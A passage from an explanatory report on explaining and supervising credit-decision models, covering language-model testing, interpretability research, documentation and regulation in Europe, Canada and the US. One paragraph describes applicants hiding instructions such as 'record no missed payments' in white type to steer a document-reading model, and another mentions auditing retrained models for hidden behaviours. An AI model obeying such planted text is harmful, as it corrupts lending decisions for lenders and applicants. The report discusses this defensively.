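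Another option is to turn off the random draw, so that the model always picks the most likely word. When Rastogi did this and asked the same 1,264 questions twice, every choice stayed the same. But this only hides how close a case was, as a fixed random seed does in SHAP. A lender can find out how close it was by rewording its instructions to the model. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tried 50 versions of the income question on one model, and its predictions were stable except for people close to the dividing line. If an applicant's result depends on the wording, a person should make the decision.

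Choosing which facts to test is harder. The model's written reasons suggest good candidates, but the lender should also test facts those reasons might leave out, such as the applicant's name and place of birth or the clerk's note about nervousness. The lender has to make each edit throughout the file. A missed payment may appear in the credit report, the bank statement and the applicant's apology for it. If the lender changes only one of these, the file contradicts itself and the test no longer isolates the effect of the missed payment.

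Testing many facts also produces false alarms. If the lender tests 20 irrelevant facts with a 95% margin of error, on average one of them will seem to matter. Rastogi made 12 comparisons and applied a stricter threshold to allow for this, and only four passed. Two more would have passed because of a bug that sometimes made the software reading the models' answers record the option a model had just rejected. A lender can reduce the risk of such misreadings by making the model give its decision in a fixed format, but should still check a sample by hand.

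The results apply to one file and one version of the model. If the supplier updates the model, the lender has to repeat the tests.

### Looking inside the model

Some researchers try to explain a language model's output by tracing the calculations that produced it. This is difficult because individual neurons, the units that do the arithmetic, often seem to respond to unrelated things.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a substitute for the neurons of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, made up of 30 million units that often stand for one recognisable concept each. The researchers call these units "features", but they are parts of the model's inner workings, not inputs. For a given prompt, the team records which units were active and how strongly each influenced the others, then removes the minor ones to produce a diagram called an attribution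 graph.

In one example, the team prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check the graph against the real model, the team suppressed the Texas units and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

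In lending, a graph like this might show that a recommendation depended on the applicant's foreign birthplace even though the written reasons never mentioned it. But the method has serious gaps. The substitute is a surrogate and, as usual with surrogates, doesn't fully match the original. The mismatch appears in the graph as error that nobody can interpret. The method also doesn't explain a major part of the model, the part that controls what information moves between words, and simply copies it from the original. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the concepts in the same model also got different results, which would be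 a problem for any supervisor trying to check a firm's map.

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that substitutes may be unnecessary. Cammarata revisits a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long taken it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but Cammarata concludes that it detects a V shape found in both. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

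Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. In 2023, the same researcher's project could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. However, the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison is on GPT-2 XL itself, where Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

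Other work broadly supports this approach. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in a related Qwen model. From a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, although comparing against random text made the task easier. Some neurons did mix meanings. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that researchers can trace a model's steps directly through its neurons, without a substitute.

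*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates a model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. One neuron helps produce the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. But a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in only about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Individual facts were usually spread over many neurons, most of which represented related concepts.

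It may be possible to interpret most neurons one at a time, but that doesn't mean a person could understand a whole decision that way. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models have to keep for each word or part of a word if their predictions are to stay almost the same. In Google's Gemma 3 family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

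The largest of these models would use about 1.4 billion neuron activations to read a loan file of 5,000 words or parts of words, which is more than the number of rows in the table for 30 yes-or-no features. Software could summarise the activations, but the supervisor would then be reading someone's selection of what mattered, which is at best explainability rather than full transparency.

Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind, raises a related objection. Even if researchers understand some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it, since a harmless-looking neuron might play a different role in combination with others. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture".

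This objection matters a great deal for supervisors because BaFin's definition of transparency requires complete understanding. The autumn's research makes it more plausible that someone could eventually explain most of a model's parts, but it doesn't give a supervisor a complete account of even one loan decision, or a standard for judging when an account is complete enough.

These methods also need access to the model's internal numbers, which suppliers of closed models don't share. Klement, in *It's not you, it's your AI*, describes an experiment in which Park and colleagues (2026) switched the investment recommendations of several open models by changing the activity of a single neuron. An adviser who uses a closed model can't look for such a neuron. The experiment also shows only that the neuron can drive the models' advice, not that it does so in ordinary use.

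For now, this research is more useful for finding things to test. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in deliberately retrained models, but that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than purpose-built classifiers. If a supervisor found that neurons connected with nationality were active while the lender's model read a file, the next step would be to change the nationality and run the file again.

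### Letting the language model read and a table decide

A lender can avoid many of these problems by not letting the language model make the decision. The model reads the documents and fills in a form with three entries: high debt, missed payment and short history. The eight-row table then determines the decision. For each entry, the model must also copy the sentence or figure it relied on, and ordinary software checks that this text appears in the file.

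The lender can now explain the decision completely. The letter to the refused applicant is the same as before, and the clerk's note, the spelling mistake and the street name can no longer directly influence the table. Testing is easier too. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a Singaporean finding that correct answers for testing generative AI can be hard to find, but here a clerk can read the same page and check whether a payment was missed.

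The explanation is only as good as the form, though. In a pilot with three small models, Rastogi found that when a model specifically complained that a profile lacked something, the profile contained it about 32% of the time. Those models were much weaker than the best current ones and were justifying a choice rather than filling in a form, so a good extraction system should have a far lower error rate, but even a low rate can do a lot of harm.

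Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 applicants have high debt, and 250 of those have missed a payment. The model reads the debt correctly but gets the missed payment wrong in 2% of files. It overlooks 5 missed payments and wrongly records one for 45 of the 2,250 applicants who always paid on time. The lender then refuses 290 people, about one in six of whom shouldn't have been refused. Each of the 45 gets a letter that correctly describes how the table produced the decision but cites a missed payment that never happened, so they can at least see which entry to dispute.

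The lender can estimate the error rate by having clerks check a random sample. If they find 10 errors in 500 files, the rate is 2%, give or take 1.2 points. If they find none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The lender should also compare the rates for different groups of applicants. If the model misreads foreign payslips more often than domestic ones, people born abroad will get more wrong refusals, even though the same table applies to everyone.

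A model can also misread text that it copies correctly. For example, it might copy a real line about a missed payment by the applicant's former spouse and attribute it to the applicant. Applicants could also hide instructions to the model in their documents, such as "record no missed payments" in white type. A software check that the copied text appears in the documents wouldn't detect a missed payment that the model left out.

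When the form asks for judgments, the design fails in a way that is harder to notice. If the lender adds an entry called "convincing explanation for the missed payment", the table still looks readable, but the language model is effectively making the decision for anyone whose case depends on that entry. A validator should therefore check whether two clerks reading the same file would almost always fill in each entry the same way. If they wouldn't, the lender again needs the repeated tests for that entry.

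An applicant may have missed the payment because the bank's own system failed. If such entries are left out, a letter explaining this would not affect a decision based on a three-column table. The lender could have the language model flag files containing information the form can't record and send them to a loan officer. The model will overlook some, so the refusal letter should also tell applicants how to ask for a person to read the file.

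## Documenting the model and judging the file

A firm should document a model well enough for an outside expert to retrace how the firm built it and why it made a particular decision. The Prudential Regulation Authority sets nearly this standard in its principles for banks. It expects documentation that lets an independent person with the right expertise understand how the model works, identify its main assumptions and limits, and reproduce its results. BaFin similarly asks for documentation that is clear to people inside and outside the firm.

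The lender's developers can describe the training once, but to make each decision retraceable they have to store every applicant's details as they stood on the day of the decision. Suppose the refused applicant shows that the missed payment was somebody else's, and a clerk overwrites the entry. An expert who reruns the case a year later gets an estimate of 10% and an approval, and can't tell whether the refusal came from a wrong entry or a fault in the model. The lender should keep the inputs, the model version, the estimate and the letter for each application. A million applications with 30 features each produce 30 million input numbers, which fit on a cheap memory stick.

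### What goes into the file

The invented lender's file could open with the entry below. It assumes that past borrowers had the same mix of features as today's applicants, of whom 25% have high debt, 10% a missed payment and 50% a short history.

| Item | Entry for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimates the risk that an applicant for a personal loan will default. Staff may not use it for business loans or for setting interest rates. |
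| Data | 10,000 past loans, 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing |
| Features | High debt: more than €20,000. Missed payment: in the past year, entered before the application. Short history: under two years. |
| Model | Table of eight default rates. The lender refuses at 20% or more. |
| Rejected alternatives | Scorecard: approved everybody. Logistic regression: approved applicants with high debt and a missed payment but a long history. |
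| Key factors | High debt together with a missed payment leads to every refusal. A short history never changes a decision. |
| Explanation method | Clear one feature at a time and rerun the model. The letter names each feature that leads to approval when cleared. This needs no reference case. |
| Test results | The model forecast 138 defaults among the 2,000 test loans, and 131 borrowers defaulted. |
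| Known limits | The 24% estimate comes from only about 100 loans. The lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. |
| Changes | Version 2 dropped the applicant's town, because the old factory closure no longer affects risk there. |
| Sample decision | Applicant with all three features: 30%, refused. With lower debt 12%, without the missed payment 10%, with a longer history 24%. |

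The first known limit is more serious than it looks, because only 100 of the 8,000 training loans went to borrowers with high debt, a missed payment and a long history. The margin of error for a rate of 24% among 100 loans is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/100), or about 8 points. The true rate could therefore be between 16% and 32%, and below 20% the lender should be approving these people. The evidence is better for the larger group of all borrowers with high debt and a missed payment, which has 200 loans and an average rate of 27%, give or take 6 points. If the file contained only the eight percentages, a reader would assume they were equally reliable.

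A model with 30 features needs a longer entry for the explanation method. If the lender uses SHAP, an expert needs the software version, the past customers whose data replace omitted features, the number of feature combinations, the random seed and the list of features whose SHAP values the lender adds together to repeat the calculation. The choice of past customers matters most, because it can change which factor ranks first.

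BaFin and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, pointed out in a 2021 consultation that explanation methods are themselves models with assumptions and weaknesses, and that many are still in testing. A firm should therefore document its explanation method as it would any other model, including the tests it failed.

Firms also need a rule for what counts as a change. German banks must report changes to the models they use to calculate minimum capital, and must sometimes wait for approval. But there is no clear line between changing a model and maintaining it, and frequent automatic retraining makes the line harder to draw. BaFin and the Bundesbank wanted banks to justify frequent retraining thoroughly. A firm could, for example, run each new version on the same 1,000 past applications, log the change if five decisions differ, and send the model back to the validators if 50 do. It should also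 compare the reasons, since a new version can refuse the same people on different grounds.

The developers shouldn't choose the sample decisions, because they tend to pick cases their method explains well. A validator could draw most of them at random and add some refusals just above the cutoff, some decisions staff overruled and some complaints the firm upheld.

### The rules in Europe and Canada

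| Rules | Date | Firms covered | What the documentation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaFin's principles | Published June 2021 | German financial firms that use algorithms in decisions | How the firm chose, trained and validated the model |
| Prudential Regulation Authority's principles | In force since May 2024 | British banks with permission to use their own models for capital | Enough for an independent expert to reproduce the results |
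| Guideline E-23 | In force from 1 May 2027 | Banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies under Canadian federal supervision | Data, assumptions, method, expert judgment, tests and limits |
| EU AI Act | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 | Developers of high-risk systems, including banks that build their own | Purpose, logic, design choices, data, tests, limits and changes |
| SR 26-2 | In force since 17 April 2026 | Mainly American banks with over $30 billion in assets | "Adequate" documentation, with no list of contents |

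BaFin published its principles on 15 June 2021 to promote responsible use of algorithms and make the risks easier to control. The principles for developing a model include documentation, and those for using it include keeping people involved in decisions and having a fallback ready. BaFin doesn't forbid black boxes. In the consultation with the Bundesbank, it accepted that better predictions may justify one but warned that the model risk could be greater.

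Under the British principles of 2023, a bank can count poor explainability as part of a model's complexity when it ranks its models by risk. Models in higher risk tiers then get stricter validation.

Canada's rules go furthest in connecting explainability to each stage of a model's life. Under *Guideline E-23*, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) expects a firm to consider how much explainability it needs when it first makes the case for a model. During development, the firm sets explainability requirements, which can vary with the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. A reviewer who didn't develop the model checks whether the explanations are good enough for the intended use. When the model goes live, the firm gives the explanations to the people who need them. OSFI added much of this after firms asked for more guidance during the consultation.

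OSFI also lists the minimum information a firm should hold on each model, such as its name, use, owner, developer and risk rating. If the risk is more than negligible, the firm should also record the model's approved uses, limitations, data sources, the people who reviewed and approved it, and the next review date. This would fit on one page per model, and an examiner could read a bank's whole list before choosing which files to open.

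E-23 has a loophole, though. A firm may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them, or if the people responsible for the model justify using it anyway. On a literal reading, a written justification is enough on its own. According to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, the guideline also doesn't prohibit any type of model. A Canadian bank could therefore approve a credit model it can barely explain, and to object, OSFI would have to argue that the justification was poor.

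The EU AI Act is the only one of the five that is itself a law. Article 11 requires the developer of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before anyone uses the system, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, including the reasons for the main design choices, what the system optimises, where the training data came from and how the system performed in tests. The developer must keep the documentation for ten years. A bank that builds its own credit model counts as the developer, and can keep the documentation with the records that financial law already requires.

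The EU postponed these duties, among others, to December 2027. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives banks a reason not to change old models.

### The lighter American guidance

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their joint 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance is known as SR 26-2, the number of its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's model risk handbook and its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

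The agencies now ask for much less documentation. In 2011, they wanted enough detail for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. The Federal Reserve's 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* includes a short paragraph explaining that adequate documentation helps a bank keep operations going and follow up on recommendations.

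The agencies discuss explainability under validation. To check whether a model is sound, a bank can examine the theory behind it, but the agencies accept that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical in some cases. This is a sensible approach to black boxes, which often have no theory to examine. However, the agencies don't define the measures or set a standard for them, so a bank could present a SHAP ranking that nobody had tested against the model.

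The guidance's definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A rule that a manager made up would fall outside it, but the eight-row table probably counts as a model because the lender estimated its percentages from past loans. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI. If the lender uses a language model to read the applicant's documents and the table to make the decision, the guidance would apply to the table but not to the reading, where most of the errors are likely to occur. The agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for tools the guidance does not cover.

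SR 26-2 isn't enforceable in itself, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank for not complying with it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe practices. An examiner can't object merely because the lender has no file on its model. But if refusal letters give false reasons, the lender has broken Regulation B, regardless of the guidance.

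Supporters of the lighter approach argue that the old guidance had become too rigid. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025) reports that the American Bankers Association wanted an update to reflect new technology and current practice. PwC's *Model risk guidance, private fund reporting and more* (2026) describes the result as a move away from detailed standards and toward firms' own judgment. Some evidence suggests that people had thought the old text was stricter than it was. In 2025, the OCC had to clarify that its guidance didn't require small banks to validate their models every year.

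American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article, accepts that the 2011 guidance suited conventional statistical models and slowed careful use of language models, but argues that removing a framework without replacing it is dangerous. Regulators wrote the 2011 guidance in response to the financial crisis, when banks relied on faulty risk models that nobody had properly challenged. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests its generative AI, and warns that excluding generative AI from the new guidance does not excuse banks from having an answer. PwC notes that the new guidance no longer sets specific expectations for boards and senior managers.

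For an ordinary credit model, the change is probably less drastic than either side suggests. The agencies still recommend independent challenge, comparison of forecasts with results, and continuous monitoring. The thinner documentation standard is the bigger loss, because an examiner who arrives two years after a model went live has little else to work from. For generative AI, the critics have the stronger case, at least for now. In April the agencies said they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, an early step toward guidance. The OCC's framework for examiners has since filled part of the gap. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

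### Models from outside suppliers

Many firms can't write a complete file because they bought the model and the supplier won't share the details. The American agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code, data or method, but still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand a supplier's model, including its design and development data. Bankers' associations had asked for a clearer division of responsibility. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, bankers associations offer recommendations for AI policy, risk management* (2024), they told the US Treasury that banks may be unable to oversee all the AI their suppliers use.

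Supervisors mostly leave responsibility for bought models with the firm. OSFI applies E-23 to these models, and Torys' *OSFI Updates And Expands Scope Of Guideline E-23 For AI Governance* (2025) warns that many AI suppliers may not yet be able to meet its standards, so the firm may have to manage the remaining risk itself. Under the EU AI Act, the supplier writes the technical documentation for the authorities, and the bank gets instructions for use, which should include information that helps explain the system's output where applicable.

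A firm can still learn a lot by running the supplier's model.

- It can score its own past borrowers and compare the forecasts with what happened. This also shows whether the model suits its customers, who may differ from the people in the supplier's data.
- It can change one entry at a time and see whether the decision changes. If the supplier sends reasons with each score, this shows whether they are true.
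- It can build a readable challenger on its own records and look closely at the applicants on whom the two models disagree.
- It can keep 500 old applications and score them again every month. If the supplier hasn't announced an update but 14 decisions have changed, the firm should ask why.

These tests can't show how the supplier prepared the training data. If clerks at other banks had entered the missed-payment flag only after a borrower stopped repaying, the firm would find out from its own defaults, a year or more later. The firm also can't change the inputs if the supplier gathers them itself, as credit bureaus do, unless the supplier provides a test system that accepts made-up applicants.

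The best time to demand such access is before signing the contract. The firm could also ask for notice of every update, a description of how the supplier calculates the reasons for a decision, and permission for the supervisor to inspect the model. The American Bankers Association favours voluntary standards and certification for AI suppliers. A certifier could examine trade secrets that the supplier won't show to a hundred banks, but the certificate wouldn't show how the model performs on a particular bank's customers. If a supplier refuses to provide both the details and the test system, the bank can't check the reasons in its refusal letters and shouldn't use the model to refuse people.

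### The American state examiners' framework

On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) published a framework to help state examiners review how firms use AI. According to the CSBS, state regulators supervise 79% of American banks, and they license many nonbank lenders. The framework creates no new requirements, and each state decides how much of it to use, according to National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* (2026). Alabama plans to use it in examinations from 2027, though not as a mandatory checklist, according to National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations* (2026).

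The examiner begins with eight questions about where and how the firm uses AI, and the answers determine how far the review goes. If a firm denies using AI or gives an unclear answer, the examiner can check its lists of suppliers, software and recent product changes before accepting the answer, according to Mondaq's *State Financial Regulators Release AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). This is useful because staff may not know that a product they bought contains a model.

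The examiner can then request documents, including the inventory of AI systems, risk assessments, test and validation results, supplier contracts and AI output that customers see, which for a lender could include refusal letters. An optional worksheet rates each use of AI as low, moderate or high risk, according to its effect on consumers, human oversight, the harm an error or outage could cause, and the sensitivity of the data. Explainability comes up under consumer protection and isn't one of these four factors, whereas the OCC counts it among its seven. According to another analysis on Mondaq (2026), examiners look at refusal notices and possible proxies for discrimination, and lenders that use AI must still give specific reasons where the law requires them.

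American insurance supervisors have a similar aid from their national association, the NAIC. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* describes it as a way to gather evidence, not a rating or certification. Part of it relies on the insurer's own view of which models are risky, so an insurer could escape closer review by understating a model's risk. As a partial safeguard, the NAIC lets regulators ask for more information about the insurer's risk assessments.

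### Checking the reasons in the file

An examiner who has the documents still has to check whether the lender told its customers the truth, and can do so by recalculating a sample of refusals.

1. **Draw the cases.** The examiner, not the bank, picks refusals at random from the complete list. If 60 random letters all turn out to be correct, the examiner can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the letters are wrong. It is worth adding some refusals just above the line, and some approved applicants who closely resemble refused ones.
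2. **Reproduce the estimates.** Bank staff run the stored inputs through the stored version of the model while the examiner watches. If the file has 30% for an applicant and the model returns 27%, the bank has lost track of either its data or its model. A match on all 60 cases also makes it unlikely that the bank has substituted a different model for the inspection.
3. **Recalculate the factors.** The examiner clears each feature in turn and notes which changes lead to approval. For 60 applicants and 30 features, this takes 1,860 runs. If no single change is enough, the examiner tries pairs.
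4. **Compare the results with the letters.** A letter is wrong if it cites a feature that made no difference or leaves out one that decided the case. The examiner should also check whether a customer could understand the wording and dispute it.
5. **Ask staff to predict a change.** The examiner shows a loan officer ten applications, each with one altered entry, and asks whether the decision would change. In half of them it should, because otherwise an officer could score well by always answering no. Somebody who guesses gets eight or more right about one time in 18.

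The fifth step tests whether loan officers understand the reasons for the model's decisions, which the other steps can't show. A bank may calculate its explanations perfectly but store them where no loan officer looks. If officers at the invented lender wrongly think that a longer account history would have helped the refused applicant, they will give bad advice and are unlikely to notice when the model makes a mistake. The manager responsible for the model should take the same test.

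Suppose a larger lender refuses 4,000 people a year, and six of the 60 letters sampled wrongly cite a short account history. The error rate is 10%, give or take about 8 points, so probably between 100 and 700 of the year's letters are wrong. The examiner then looks for what the six have in common. If the lender sent all of them after it updated the model in March, the model may be sound and the letter software may still be using the old version's settings.

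If the bank used SHAP to choose its reasons, the examiner should also recalculate the attributions with the settings recorded in the file. A match shows that the bank followed its own method, but not that the method suited the purpose.

### From findings to a decision

SR 26-2 and the CSBS framework don't prescribe a response to each finding, so examiners need their own scale. The following one would be reasonable.

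| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The estimates and reasons match, staff can predict most changes, and the file states the model's limits | Accept |
| The model is sound, but some letters are wrong or the file lacks settings that the bank can still supply | Accept with conditions and a deadline |
| The reasons are reliable for most applicants but not for an identifiable group | Restrict the model to the cases it handles well |
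| The bank can't reproduce its decisions or name the factors behind refusals, or a main factor stands in for a prohibited one | Refuse or suspend |

The supervisor would impose conditions on the lender with 4,000 refusals. The lender would have to correct the letter software, find everyone who received a wrong letter since March and write to them again. The new letters matter because the wrong ones may have led some people to spend months building up an account history when they should have paid off debt.

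A supervisor would find it harder to judge a model that works well but that the bank can explain only in outline. Even if the supervisor grants an exception for a clearly better model, the reasons in the refusal letters still have to be true. But if the supervisor suspends the model, the simpler one that replaces it may refuse some good customers. If the bank has kept this challenger model up to date, the supervisor can compare the harm from those refusals with the harm from false reasons. Otherwise the bank may have to make decisions by hand for a while, which gives it a strong argument for more time.

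American examiners have less discretion than the scale suggests. They can't impose conditions just because a bank departed from SR 26-2, so they need to connect the finding to a legal duty or an unsafe practice. Inaccurate refusal letters are easy to tie to Regulation B, but a missing random seed is not, unless the bank can no longer show that its letters were accurate.

The invented lender's file would justify a restriction. Its letters are right and its staff can learn the rule in a minute, but the 24% estimate for applicants with high debt, a missed payment and a long history comes from only about 100 loans. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is above 20%, the lender would need about 440. If it makes the other 340 loans at €10,000 each and loses €6,000 on every default, it would lose almost €490,000 at the estimated rate. It would be cheaper to have a loan officer read these applications,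 about 125 in every 10,000, and let the table decide the rest. The officer would then have to record the reasons for each refusal, because the letter could no longer take them from the table alone.
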